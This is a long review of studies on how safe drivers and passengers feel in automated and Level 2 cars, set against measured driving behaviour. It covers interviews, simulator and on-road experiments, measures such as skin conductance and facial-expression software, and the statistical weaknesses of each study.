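They again searched the transcripts for pairs of words within a 20-word window, this time with a longer list built using a language model to find related terms. They then classified each passage by whether the feature had worked as Tesla described and by whether the driver trusted it or viewed its safety positively.

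These were the situations they found:

| Feature | Worked as specified, positive feeling | Worked as specified, negative feeling | Did not work as specified, negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Braked to prevent an unexpected collision | Prevented a collision, but braked in a way the driver disliked | Braked for nothing, or missed a real obstacle |
| Collision warning | Warned of a collision the driver had not seen coming | Warned about a vehicle that was still far away | False or missing warnings; alarms after the system restarted; no warning of a fast-approaching vehicle |
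| Lane departure avoidance | Kept the lane on long, complex highway trips; spared the driver small steering corrections | Kept the lane but went too close to other objects | Kept the car in the wrong lane |
| Blind spot monitoring | Showed objects in the blind spot | None | Sunlight stopped the sensors working properly |

The researchers found no passage in which a driver felt positive about a feature that had malfunctioned. For lane departure avoidance and blind spot monitoring, more than 80% of passages described a feature that worked and a driver who felt positive. Passages about emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. One driver was grateful that the car made an emergency stop when the car ahead halted suddenly. Another had to take over to avoid a piece of wood on the highway, which the car would have driven over without alerting the driver.

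This does not necessarily contradict the 2024 study, where drivers felt safe in 13 mentions of a mismatch, because the two studies used different definitions. A mismatch in 2024 meant that the car had not met the driver's expectations, while a failure in 2025 meant that a safety feature had not done what Tesla said it would. The driver who liked the long turn signal would be an exception only under the 2024 definition, because nothing had malfunctioned.

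The two studies also looked at different kinds of driving. In 2024 the researchers searched for remarks about ordinary braking and lane changes, and in 2025 for remarks about four features that mostly exist to prevent collisions. For emergency braking, their program searched for a word such as "emergency" or "urgent" close to a word such as "braking". The stop-sign driver's account of a late but ordinary stop contains no such word. Both results could be right, because a driver who stays calm about a late stop may not stay calm when emergency braking fails.

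### What drivers cannot report

The count of zero for malfunctions with positive feelings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers learned about both the malfunction and the feeling from the same driver. They could count a passage in this category only if the driver noticed that a feature had failed, described the failure clearly enough for them to recognise it, and still spoke well of the feature.

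Drivers could not report failures they had not noticed. If the blind spot monitor fails to detect a motorcycle, the driver does not see it either, and the motorcyclist brakes in time, the driver may later praise the monitor. The study would count this as a feature that worked and a driver who felt safe. Unnoticed failures like this would matter most to anyone who relies on drivers' feelings to judge safety, but the method would either miss them or count them as successes.

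The same problem affects the 2024 study. As an example of tracked reasons, Suryana and colleagues quote a driver who did not want to be bothered with changing lanes and said: "I know the car is safe, it will do it properly." The driver was expressing confidence, not describing a lane change. If researchers treat confidence as evidence that the car behaved as expected, they will find that confidence and good behaviour go together whatever the car does. In both papers, Suryana and colleagues recommend that future studies compare what drivers say with data recorded by the vehicle.

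It can also be hard to classify a failure from a driver's account. One driver was on a two-lane road when the left lane became a turning lane, and the car "just kept driving right through it". Suryana and colleagues write that lane departure avoidance was working as intended, since it kept the car within its lane, but they classify the case as a malfunction and later say they could not determine the cause. Reclassifying it would add a dangerous case to those in which the feature worked as specified. It would not create a malfunction that a driver felt positive about, because this driver found it "really scary".

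Tesla also warns in its manual that weather and obscured lane markings can affect its systems, so one could argue that a sensor blinded by the sun has reached a disclosed limit and still meets its specification. Suryana and colleagues treated it as a malfunction, which is reasonable, but no second coder checked such decisions independently. They acknowledge that this leaves room for researcher bias.

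### Features that worked and still felt unsafe

In three of the situations in the table, the feature worked as Tesla described, but each driver had a specific worry that made them feel unsafe or uncomfortable.

One driver described the car warning of a collision and slamming on the brakes for a vehicle turning left some 200 metres ahead. At 25 metres per second, the car would have needed 8 seconds to get there, and the driver thought the other vehicle would easily be gone by then. The driver worried that someone behind would run into them. Another driver complained that the car braked hesitantly in traffic that had begun to speed up, when people behind expect a car to keep its speed. Such braking can avert a collision in front but make one behind more likely, and a specification for emergency braking may cover only what is in front.

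A third driver felt very unsafe when the car kept to its lane but came far too close to vehicles parked on the right. The car did not hit anything, but the driver may have been reacting to a real risk, because a small gap leaves less room if somebody opens a door or steps out between the parked vehicles. Nobody measured the gap, so we can't tell whether it was dangerous or only smaller than this driver liked.

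Unease in these cases, as in the 2024 data, was a sign that the driver expected something different. It did not mean that the feature was broken. All three cases would probably count as mismatches under the 2024 test. Neither the unease nor the specification shows whether the driver or Tesla had the better idea of how much room to leave.

This group is also hard to distinguish from the malfunctions. Another driver described "phantom braking" (braking for an obstacle that is not there) when oncoming cars approached on narrow roads. The researchers classified this as a malfunction, but they classified the braking for a distant turning car as normal operation. To the driver, both are hard braking for a vehicle that posed no threat, and only recorded data could show whether the software had made an error or had kept a wide safety margin.

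### When drivers felt safe enough to look away

In trust ratings from the interviews, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found that 93% of participants trusted Autopilot and none distrusted it, while 42% trusted FSD Beta and 36% did not. Drivers were also less ready to take over when using Autopilot than when using FSD Beta. One driver in the 2025 paper explained that Autopilot had "never done as much wrong", so they looked at the scenery and let their guard down.

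These drivers distinguished between the two systems, trusting Autopilot more than FSD Beta. That made sense, because FSD Beta handled city streets, where there is more to get wrong, and many drivers described its mistakes. Tesla had also emailed FSD Beta users a warning that the system might "do the wrong thing at the worst time", which could have lowered their trust before they saw it make any mistake. The drivers may still have trusted Autopilot too much or too little.

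Many drivers did not watch the road as a Level 2 system requires. Nordhoff and colleagues found that drivers became complacent with Autopilot over time. Some hung weights on the steering wheel to make the car register a hand, and some slept. One participant in Nordhoff and Hagenzieker's paper felt safe enough to take their eyes off the road "for a couple minutes", during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels more than two miles. Another had written a whole email while driving a Tesla whose cabin camera they knew was not monitoring them. They said they could not do this in their other Tesla because its camera did monitor them.

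Ignorance of the rules explains little of this. 79% of respondents correctly said that Autopilot did not make driving autonomous, and 90% knew that it was a hands-on feature. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding the system correctly did not guarantee that people used it properly. The driver with the email, for example, understood the monitoring well enough to know which car would allow it.

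This weakens the idea that drivers can safely feel at ease because taking over is easy. Taking over is easy only for a driver who is watching the road, and several participants said that feeling safe made them watch it less. One of them, the driver who had admired the car's choice of lane, felt "safe enough to become complacent" with Autopilot on the highway, but most unsafe when the car merged. Unease probably kept this driver alert at the on-ramp, where they had seen the car struggle, but they would have been least prepared for a rare failure on the open highway.

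Nordhoff and Hagenzieker propose a model in which people judge what the system can do, come to trust it, feel safe as a result, and then use it more or watch it less. Their experience of using it then affects how they judge it. The researchers have not tested the model, and they note that participants may have used the words for trust and safety interchangeably. Watching the system less could also partly cause people to feel safe, since a driver who looks away for ten seconds without incident has a new reason to feel safe. A single interview, in which people look back over months of driving, cannot show which came first.

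## Experiments that compare ratings with measured driving

The Tesla interviews relied only on drivers' accounts of what the car did. Experimenters can measure gaps, speeds and steering directly and compare them with people's ratings. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, using a driving simulator and 24 people aged 23 to 36, recruited from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology.

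Participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. In each trial they drove 1.4 kilometres along a two-lane rural road and moved into the oncoming lane to overtake slower traffic. The simulator held their speed at 50 km/h, so they could only steer. The automated steering followed a path the researchers had recorded beforehand, which in every automated trial would have taken the car into the side of a motorcyclist. The system failed silently, as if it had not detected the motorcyclist. Participants knew that the system might cause collisions and that they had to intervene if it drove unsafely.

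Each participant drove one manual trial and eight automated ones, four for each of two ways of sharing the steering. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel continuously, and the driver feels the automation's force through it. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation lets go when the driver pushes on the wheel hard enough, and gradually takes over again once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second. After every automated trial, participants answered seven questions on a ten-point scale about how safe they felt, how much they trusted the car, how much control and responsibility they felt they had, whether the car understood them, whether they understood the car, and whether they and the car worked together.

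### Predicted and unpredicted results

George and colleagues first ran a confirmatory analysis to test their hypotheses about how some of the ratings would relate to the recorded driving. They then searched for relationships they had not predicted. An exploratory search can suggest ideas for later experiments, but it also turns up more coincidences. The researchers had no hypotheses about feeling safe or trusting the car, so all their results on those two ratings are exploratory.

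| Rating | Relationship with the recorded driving | Slope (β) | p | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car understood me | Lower with more conflict between the driver's and the automation's steering | −0.34 | 0.001 | Confirmatory, as predicted |
| Control | Higher with slower reactions to the failure | 0.24 | 0.01 | Confirmatory, opposite to prediction |
| Feeling safe | Lower with more jerk | −0.22 | 0.01 | Exploratory |
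| Feeling safe | Higher with more time in the oncoming lane | 0.22 | 0.04 | Exploratory |
| Trust | Higher with more deviation from the planned path | 0.24 | 0.01 | Exploratory |
| Trust | Higher with more time in the oncoming lane | 0.24 | 0.05 | Exploratory |

Each slope is the change in a rating when one measure of driving rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The slopes for safety and trust are small, and chance could have produced some of them. The researchers compared each of these two ratings with nine measures, which gives 18 slopes. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of the 18 would look significant even if no relationship existed. Correcting for 18 tests would have lowered the threshold to about 0.003, and none of the four significant results would have met it. The researchers did not correct because they preferred some false positives to missing a real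 relationship. The result for steering conflict is stronger because it would remain significant after a correction for all 15 confirmatory tests of the ratings.

The negative slope for jerk is consistent with rough driving making people feel unsafe, but the simulator did not move, so participants never felt a jolt. They also caused some of the jerk themselves. A driver who noticed the motorcyclist late and swerved would increase the jerk and probably feel unsafe too, so the near miss would explain both the jerk and the rating.

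It is unclear whether spending more time in the oncoming lane was safer. Staying there longer increases a car's exposure to oncoming traffic, but a car that moves back too early can hit the vehicle it has just passed. One participant complained that the automation had moved back too early and nearly caused a crash. The trust result is also hard to interpret, because the planned path led to a collision and drivers had to leave it. They may have trusted the car more when it let them steer where they wanted, which is different from trusting the automation to steer.

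George and colleagues expected people who reacted sooner to feel more in control, but found the opposite. They suggest that drivers who feel in control become complacent, or that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like being in control. They doubt that complacency is the reason, because participants both reacted faster and felt more in control under shared control. However, the link between feeling in control and reacting later comes from comparing trials that used the same way of sharing the steering, so complacency could still explain it.

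Drivers could feel that the car understood them even though its controller followed a fixed path with fixed settings and could not adapt to them. George and colleagues point out that a well-tuned steering wheel may be enough to give people this feeling.

### Time to collision and feeling safe

The researchers measured the danger of each failure by the lowest time to collision with the motorcyclist. They report no relationship between this time and how safe drivers felt. They had predicted that drivers would feel less in control after coming closer to a collision, but found no evidence of that either (β = 0.03, p = 0.62). A 95% confidence interval calculated from that p-value runs from about −0.10 to 0.16, so a strong relationship between time to collision and felt control is unlikely.

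This analysis might have missed an effect of time to collision on people's sense of safety for two reasons. First, participants rated a whole trial of about 103 seconds, whereas the lowest time to collision described one moment in it. Second, the analysis held jerk constant. If a close call made drivers swerve, and both made them feel unsafe, the slope for jerk would include part of the effect of the close call.

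George and colleagues report one exploratory relationship, under traded control, between time to collision and how well understood drivers felt. They describe it as positive, which would mean that drivers felt better understood when the car kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist, but the slope they print is negative (β = −0.253, p = 0.03), which would mean the opposite. The result can't support either conclusion until the researchers resolve this contradiction.

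Ratings matched measured safety better when shared control was compared with traded control. Time to collision was longer under shared control, by about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.03), and participants also rated shared control as safer and more trustworthy. The researchers had predicted the difference in time to collision, but their comparison of the ratings was exploratory. People may have preferred shared control because it kept them further from the motorcyclist, or because the steering felt less abrupt. Several participants said that traded control pushed the wheel more invasively.

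### A formula for perceived risk

Researchers can test how ratings depend on danger by controlling the danger and asking people about each event immediately afterwards. *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 25 licensed drivers in a motorway simulator that did not move. The drivers supervised a Level 2 system at 100 km/h. A car cut in front of them from a slip road just as the vehicle ahead of it braked hard to 60 km/h.

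The merging car left an initial gap of 5, 15 or 25 metres, and the braking was 2, 5 or 8 m/s². Each driver went through ten events twice. Nine covered every combination of gap and braking, and the tenth had hard braking but no merging. After each event, the experimenter asked how dangerous it had been and how far the driver trusted the automation, given its performance so far. The first answer measures perceived risk, which is the reverse of perceived safety.

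He and colleagues fitted this formula to the answers:

perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(smallest gap) − 0.038 × years licensed − 0.201 × braking + 0.470 × gender.

The gap is in metres, and ln is the natural logarithm, which fits their regression figures. Braking is a negative number, so harder braking raises the score. For a driver who has had a licence for ten years, a smallest gap of 5 metres with braking of −8 m/s² gives

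9.384 − 3.980 − 0.380 + 1.608 = 6.6

before the gender term. A smallest gap of 20 metres with braking of −2 m/s² gives 2.0. The gender term shifts both scores by the same amount, so for any one driver the tighter event scores 4.6 points higher. The gap accounts for 3.4 of those points and the braking for 1.2.

The formula uses the logarithm of the gap, so halving the gap always adds 1.7 points to perceived risk. Cutting the gap from 20 metres to 10 has the same effect as cutting it from 10 to 5.

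Trust depended more on the shortest time to collision. The trust formula subtracts 6.265 divided by this time in seconds, so a drop from 10 seconds to 5 lowers trust by only 0.6 points, while a drop from 2 seconds to 1 lowers it by 3.1. Many drivers' trust hardly changed until a crash was very near, and 12 of the 25 drivers rated their trust at 7 or more after every event except the most dangerous one.

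The formula for perceived risk predicts a group's average rating much better than one person's rating. It accounts for 94% of the variation between events when the ratings are averaged over participants, but only 49% of the variation in individual ratings. Its typical error for an individual rating is 1.8 points, which rose to 2.4 when He and colleagues tested it on ratings from five more people, two of whom had not taken part before. A carmaker could use the formula to predict which of two merges most people will find more frightening, but not to work out from one driver's rating how close a merge was.

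He and colleagues left three participants out of the formulas because their cars had almost touched the vehicle ahead in the most dangerous event. This was reasonable, since the drivers' own braking and noise in the simulated controls had changed those events, but it means the formulas do not cover the events that came closest to a crash. One of the three thought there had been a crash and was one of only two participants who trusted the automation less after the drive. Average trust rose from 6.8 to 7.9 out of 10.

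In the experiment by He and colleagues, the automation's software stayed the same and only the behaviour of other vehicles varied. Trust in the automation still fell when another car cut in closely. The drop in trust could be a mistake, since the merging driver had created the danger, or a reasonable inference about the automation, which reacted to a merging car only once the car's centre had crossed the lane marking. A driver might not notice this delay at a gap of 25 metres but would see its consequences at 5 metres.

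To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to keep the traffic the same and change how the automated car reacts. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) describes an online experiment that includes such changes. Its 105 events vary in speed, gap and braking, and in some of them the cruise control reacts cautiously, mildly or aggressively to a merging vehicle.

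### Headway on real roads

The simulator experiment by He cannot show whether drivers respond to the gap in metres, the headway in seconds or the time to collision, because the three measures rose and fell together and the formulas worked almost as well with one as with another. The measures rise and fall together less often in ordinary traffic.

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla on an 83-kilometre route near Delft and Rotterdam. Toyota Motor Europe, where Gentner worked, funded the study. Participants drove parts of the route manually and parts with steering support and adaptive cruise control set to a headway of 1.8 seconds. An experimenter in the back seat asked for trust ratings every 40 seconds, and participants squeezed a sensor under their right thumb whenever they perceived risk.

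The automation kept longer headways than the drivers did. The number of headways below 0.8 seconds fell from 80.6 to 11.4 an hour on quiet highways and from 66.3 to 42.2 on busy ones. The automation did not change how often time to collision fell below 3 seconds. Despite the longer headways, perceived risk did not change significantly (p = 0.29), and trust in the overall situation was about 2 percentage points lower with the automation on.

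Stapel and colleagues conclude that the cruise control reduced a risk that drivers were not aware of. This is plausible, but the thumb sensor could hardly have detected a drop in perceived risk. Participants reported risk in only 3.2% of short headways. On quiet highways, there were 69 fewer short headways an hour with cruise control on. At that reporting rate, drivers would have squeezed the sensor about two fewer times an hour. Each driver spent about 17 minutes on quiet highways in total, so the expected difference was less than one squeeze per person.

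Comparing different kinds of event is more informative. Participants reported risk in 5.3% of cases of short time to collision and 6.5% of cases of strong braking. Stapel and colleagues write that drivers "often" perceived a short time to collision as risky, but 5.3% is about one case in 19. Skin conductance is better evidence of a difference between events. On average, it rose clearly when time to collision was short but did not change when headway was short.

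The steering support conflicted with the driver about three times a minute, but drivers who experienced more conflicts did not trust the automation significantly less. With about 25 drivers, only a correlation of about 0.4 or stronger would have been significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. George and colleagues found that conflict made drivers feel less understood, but found no such relationship with trust.

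Stapel and colleagues also contradict themselves on how trust relates to perceived risk, describing a strong positive correlation in their discussion and a strong negative one in their conclusions. The negative one is more likely to be correct, because people usually trust a car less when they think it is putting them at risk. A study by He and colleagues found a correlation between trust and perceived risk of −0.92 for ratings averaged by event and −0.65 for individual ratings.

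### Driving style and the presence of a pedestrian

People's ratings also depend on what the car might hit. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025), 32 people sat in a simulator that tilted and shook to reproduce a real car's movements on a test track. The car took a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign, driving in either a calm or a dynamic style. The dynamic style brought it closer in time to a collision before it stopped. In half the rides, a pedestrian crossed the road at the stop sign. Participants turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they were, from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

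Comfort fell further with the dynamic style than with the calm one. A crossing pedestrian made no significant difference with the calm style, but with the dynamic style comfort fell about twice as far when the pedestrian was there. The car approached and braked the same way whether or not anyone was crossing, so neither jerk nor hard braking can explain the difference. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that people considered how bad the consequences would be if the car failed to stop.

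Participants' responses to the pedestrian are also the best evidence that the knob measured perceived risk. They used it to rate comfort, and a sharp bend can be unpleasant without seeming dangerous, so the difference in ratings between the two driving styles would be ambiguous on its own. Some participants said they trusted the calm car more after it braked in time for the pedestrian, and comfort generally rose once the car had stopped.

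Other drivers form opinions of automated vehicles too. *Would you trust a vehicle merging into your lane?* (2023) examines merging in congested traffic from the viewpoint of the driver already in the lane. It suggests that this driver may trust the merging vehicle more if it slows cooperatively, and if it acts decisively when time is short. A vehicle that hesitates for the sake of safety could therefore lose the trust of people around it.

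### How each measure works and fails

A single question is quick and easy to answer, so researchers can ask it after every trial, but its wording matters a great deal. He and colleagues asked how dangerous an event was, while George and colleagues asked whether people had felt safe in the vehicle. A driver who has just avoided a motorcyclist could call the event dangerous but still feel safe because they kept both hands on the wheel. He and colleagues also asked for trust "according to the previous performance of the system", which encouraged people to base trust on what had just happened. This may partly explain why trust and perceived risk were so closely related in their data.

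Longer questionnaires can cover more than one aspect of a feeling but may also mix safety with convenience. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, review ways to measure how safe people feel around robots. Common questionnaires cover whether the robot obstructed the person, whether the person could keep their preferred speed, and their overall impression. On such a scale, a cautious automated car that held up the traffic behind it might score as less safe than one that took a risk to get out of the way. Scarì and colleagues recommend combining questionnaires with other measures.

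Continuous pressing was meant to avoid memory errors by having people report risk as they perceive it. It worked well in He's simulator, where drivers only had to watch, and the force of the press matched the rating they gave afterwards. Stapel and colleagues used almost the same device on the road, where participants also had to drive, and got poor results. Of their 30 participants, 15 sometimes forgot to press, 15 sometimes pressed late and 5 pressed by accident, while only 8 had no difficulty.

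The missing presses are unlikely to be random. Drivers are busiest when they are avoiding a collision, and may then have no attention left to press the sensor. If so, the record would show no perceived risk at the moment they felt the most.

Van Elburg's knob had similar problems, although its users did not have to drive. Two participants turned it only at the very end of a ride or not at all, and another misunderstood how it worked. Van Elburg and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison by Su, Brooks and Jia in which people rated their comfort either by pressing continuously or at intervals on a smartphone. The interval ratings were more repeatable and less biased.

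Skin conductance responds to perceived danger and can be measured without asking people to report anything. Two electrodes measure how well the skin conducts electricity, which increases when sweat glands become active, and people cannot consciously control this. In Stapel's study, skin conductance peaked on average 1.25 seconds before the car braked hardest, which suggests that drivers were reacting to the danger rather than to the effort of braking.

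But a rise in skin conductance can also come from mental effort or motion sickness, and many risky events produce no clear rise. Stapel and colleagues could distinguish the response from ordinary variation in fewer than half of events. They trained a neural network to recognise risky events from skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size, but it labelled as uneventful 36% of the moments when drivers had reported risk. In He's experiment, the sensor produced usable recordings for only two participants.

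Van Elburg and colleagues are more optimistic because their neural network could predict comfort from skin conductance. However, it predicted comfort better from the car's accelerations. Its average error on new data was 1.66 points with skin conductance, 1.33 with accelerations and 1.35 with both. The study used only two driving styles and one route, so the network may have learned when during the ride people usually felt uncomfortable. It might do much worse on a different road.

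Facial expression was the least successful measure. Van Elburg and colleagues filmed participants during the dynamic ride with the pedestrian and used software to check their faces for six emotions. The software could analyse 24 people, 15 of whom kept a neutral expression throughout. Of the other nine, eight looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four looked surprised. The software detected fear least of the six emotions. If a car used this software to monitor its passengers, the software could misclassify a smile of relief after a near miss as enjoyment.

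The software may have caused some of the failure, since it was known to confuse fear with sadness or surprise. The camera was also above eye level, and the eye-tracking glasses hid part of the face. But when van Elburg and colleagues watched the videos themselves, they saw no reactions that the software had missed. Participants knew they were in a simulator, so their faces might show more fear on a real road.

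Braking and foot position measure reliance, and they do not always match trust. Drivers in He's experiment tended to brake harder when they trusted the automation less, but only 7 of the 25 braked at all. Stapel and colleagues filmed the pedals during drives on the road and found no relationship between changes in a driver's trust and how long the driver's foot was away from the pedals. Drivers moved their feet away more as the trip went on, perhaps just to sit more comfortably.

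### Which features of driving the ratings follow

The clearest evidence that driving behavior affects ratings is for small gaps, hard braking and short times to collision. He et al. controlled the merging distance and the braking and varied the order of events, so it is reasonable to conclude that the more dangerous events raised ratings of risk and lowered ratings of trust. The evidence for jerk is weaker because none of the researchers controlled it. In van Elburg's experiment, the researchers chose the driving style, but the dynamic style changed the cornering, braking and time to collision together, so any of them could have reduced comfort.

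The results of He's and George's experiments probably differ more because of the experiments' designs than because of how people feel about time to collision. The drivers in He's experiment experienced events that ranged from harmless to nearly a crash, and they rated each one straight away. The drivers in George's experiment faced a motorcyclist in every automated trial, so the danger varied less, and they gave one rating for the whole trial. People who answer a survey about months of driving are even further from any one close call, and their answers may contain little information about it.

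In *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (2023), He, Happee and Wang predict perceived risk from how difficult it would be to avoid a collision and how severe the collision would be. They measure difficulty by how much the car would have to change its velocity, by braking or steering, to be safe. A small gap, a high closing speed and a hard-braking car ahead all increase the required change, which could explain why each of them affects perceived risk. The model generally outperformed three others on data from merging and obstacle avoidance.

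This model also allows for nearby vehicles behaving unexpectedly, so it can assign some risk to close following at a steady speed, which time to collision misses. Drivers on the road rarely reported risk when headway was short, perhaps because they were used to it. An automated car that followed too closely might therefore feel normal to them until the car in front braked.

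## Experiments in which feelings and safety come apart

People rate risk higher when gaps shrink and cars brake hard, but their ratings may also depend on other things. Researchers can test this by keeping the driving the same and changing something irrelevant to it, such as the car's voice. If people then feel safer, the voice is the reason. Researchers can also make a situation more dangerous and see whether people stay as confident as before.

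Passengers learn little about a car's safety from one short ride, so it's reasonable for their feelings to depend on other information too, such as whether a human is driving, even when the driving stays the same. But their ratings then reflect what they already believed as well as how the car drove, and a manufacturer could raise the ratings without making the car any safer.

### The same driving with a human or a computer in charge

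*Real autonomous driving from a passenger's perspective*, by Strauch, Mühl and colleagues at Ulm University in Germany, describes two experiments on passengers' trust in human and automated drivers and on where the passengers looked. In the first, 11 students rode twice along a public route in a research vehicle, once driven by a human and once by the automation. They trusted the human more, with an average rating of 4.61 for the human and 4.30 for the automation (p = 0.03).

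The automation slowed more for bends and stop lines than the human did, and took 36 seconds longer over a route of about four minutes. However, the passengers already trusted the human more by 0.24 points before setting off, and by 0.37 points afterwards. The researchers found no significant difference in how much the two rides changed trust (p = 0.25). Much of the gap therefore seems to have come from the passengers' expectations, although 11 people are too few to be sure.

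In the second experiment, 24 students sat in the passenger seat of a simulator for four trips along the same 8.6 kilometres of motorway. The automation controlled the car on every trip, but on two of them the experimenter in the driver's seat held the wheel and pretended to drive. The driving was the same on every trip except for slight random variations in the last two overtaking manoeuvres, which were included so that passengers would not notice the trick.

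The researchers also varied the driving style. In the defensive style, the car began to overtake 150 metres behind the vehicle ahead, and in the sporty style 80 metres behind. At the top speed of 130 km/h, these are headways of 4.2 and 2.2 seconds. If the vehicle ahead had been standing still, the defensive car could have stopped with normal braking, while the sporty one would have needed to brake as hard as it could. The passengers' average trust was as follows:

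| Driving style | Human seemed to be driving | Automation was driving |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 5.69 | 4.75 |
| Sporty | 4.18 | 4.05 |

Passengers trusted the apparent human more overall (p < 0.05), and the difference was largest for the defensive style, at 0.94 points or about 0.8 standard deviations. Each passenger also gave five descriptions of each trip. For the same defensive driving, 90 descriptions were positive and 19 negative when a human seemed to be driving, compared with 73 positive and 41 negative when the automation seemed to be. Afterwards, 15 passengers said they would rather have a human drive them, nine had no preference and nobody chose the automation.

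Still, driving style affected trust about twice as much as the supposed driver did (an average of 1.1 points versus 0.5). Passengers trusted the defensive automation more than the sporty human. Their trust therefore depended partly on a real safety margin and partly on a false belief about who was driving. Skin conductance was higher with the sporty style but did not differ significantly between the supposed human and the automation.

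People commonly prefer careful driving. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* describes research by Yusof and colleagues in which people tended to accept a defensive automated car even if they drove differently themselves. *In the passenger seat* reports that reactions to automated control also vary with how much people trusted automation beforehand. In the Ulm simulator, passengers with no preference between a human driver and automation gave higher trust ratings overall than those who preferred a human.

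Xie (2025) criticises earlier research for relying on simulators and staged drives, which do not expose people to risk or realistic vehicle motion. This criticism applies to the Ulm simulator, because its passengers were never in danger. On a real motorway, people might pay more attention to the gap ahead and less to who is driving, or they might find it even more reassuring to see a human driving.

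### A name, a voice and an introduction

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) tested whether people trust a car more if it seems to have a mind. They randomly assigned 100 people to an ordinary simulated car, an automated one, or an automated one called Iris. Both automated cars could steer and control their speed in the same way, but Iris also had a female gender and a recorded human voice. The voice explained the car's features from almost the same script that the experimenter read to people in the unnamed car.

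After driving for about six minutes, participants answered eight questions about trust, including how safe they would feel if they owned such a car. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that Waytz and colleagues had made practically unavoidable. The researchers measured how much each participant's heart sped up, and 42 students watched videos of the participants and rated how startled they looked. The researchers counted a calmer reaction as a sign of greater trust.

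The differences between Iris and the unnamed automated car were:

| Measure | Difference in standard deviations | p |
|---|---|---|
| The car seemed able to sense, anticipate and plan | 0.65 | 0.002 |
| Answers to the trust questions | about 0.3 | 0.14 |
| Calmness in the crash | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| Answers and calmness combined | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Less blame for the crash | 0.44 | 0.03 |

People rated Iris as more capable, although it had no extra driving abilities. Similarly, drivers in George and colleagues' simulator felt understood by a controller that could not adapt to them.

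The evidence that Iris's name and voice increased trust is weaker. Participants' answers about trust did not differ significantly between Iris and the unnamed automated car, so the conclusion depends largely on treating calmness as trust. Someone might stay calmer because a friendly voice has been talking to them, whatever they think of the car's driving. Calmness also did not match reported trust for the other cars. Participants said they trusted the unnamed automated car much more than others trusted the ordinary car (0.98 standard deviations), but they were no calmer during the crash.

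The study found no sign that the voice made people watch the road less. They looked away 2.7% of the time with Iris and 2.8% in the unnamed car. This is weak evidence, since each course lasted about six minutes. General Motors partly funded the study.

Explanations from the car can also affect trust, but the evidence that one way of giving them works better than another is weak. In Avgousti's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, 36 people rode in a simulated Level 5 car that explained its actions in speech or text. Spoken explanations raised trust more than written ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

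The car also had optional buttons, and participants who liked them trusted the car more. Avgousti concludes that even minimal controls can foster trust. However, this correlation could have another cause. People who were comfortable with automation in general also trusted the car more, and that comfort may have led them to like the buttons too.

Information given before a drive can change how safe it is. Researchers in Munich gave 40 people introductory information that either promoted or lowered their trust in a Level 3 car. During a 17-minute simulated motorway drive, the participants then had to take over to avoid a collision. The group given the trust-promoting information watched the road less and took over more than a second later on average. Six of them hit the obstacle, while nobody in the other group did. Both groups had the same car, so the trust-promoting information made the drive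 more dangerous by changing how people relied on the car.

### Drivers who hit an object in plain view

Trust can also stay high when danger increases. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo Cars employees whose jobs did not involve developing automated driving. On a test track, each supervised a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h, steering and keeping its distance very reliably for half an hour. The car ahead then swerved to reveal an obstacle in the lane, either a full garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. Drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle in a bend 14 seconds before reaching it, but once the car ahead swerved, they had about three seconds.

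For the first 30 drivers, the Volvo braked by itself. They had heard that it could drive itself the whole way but that they should still supervise it. Only six steered away from the obstacle, and only one of them did so before the car began to brake. During the drive, 11 had looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. On average, they rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at about 6 out of 7. The car stopped, so their trust turned out to be justified, but they would have had no more warning if it had not been going to stop.

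For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake for the obstacle. Before driving, 16 of them read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility. The remaining 60 had half an hour of training, which included a video explaining that the car would not detect some obstacles and that the driver would have to brake or steer. All 76 received reminders if they looked away too much, and half of the trained drivers also received reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. The numbers who crashed were:

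| Preparation | Reminders | Garbage bag | Balloon car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | 5 of 16 | Not tested |
| Training | Eyes on the road | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. The reminders improved how drivers watched the road and held the wheel, but Victor and colleagues found no significant difference in crashes between the groups. Of the nine drivers who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel, seven had their hands on it beforehand.

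Victor and colleagues conclude that looking at the danger is not enough and that drivers must also understand that they need to act. The best evidence comes from the five drivers who had read the manual and hit the bag, all of whom looked at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. The evidence from the trained drivers is more mixed, because about six of the 16 who crashed had glanced away at some point in those five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Brief inattention may have contributed to some of the crashes.

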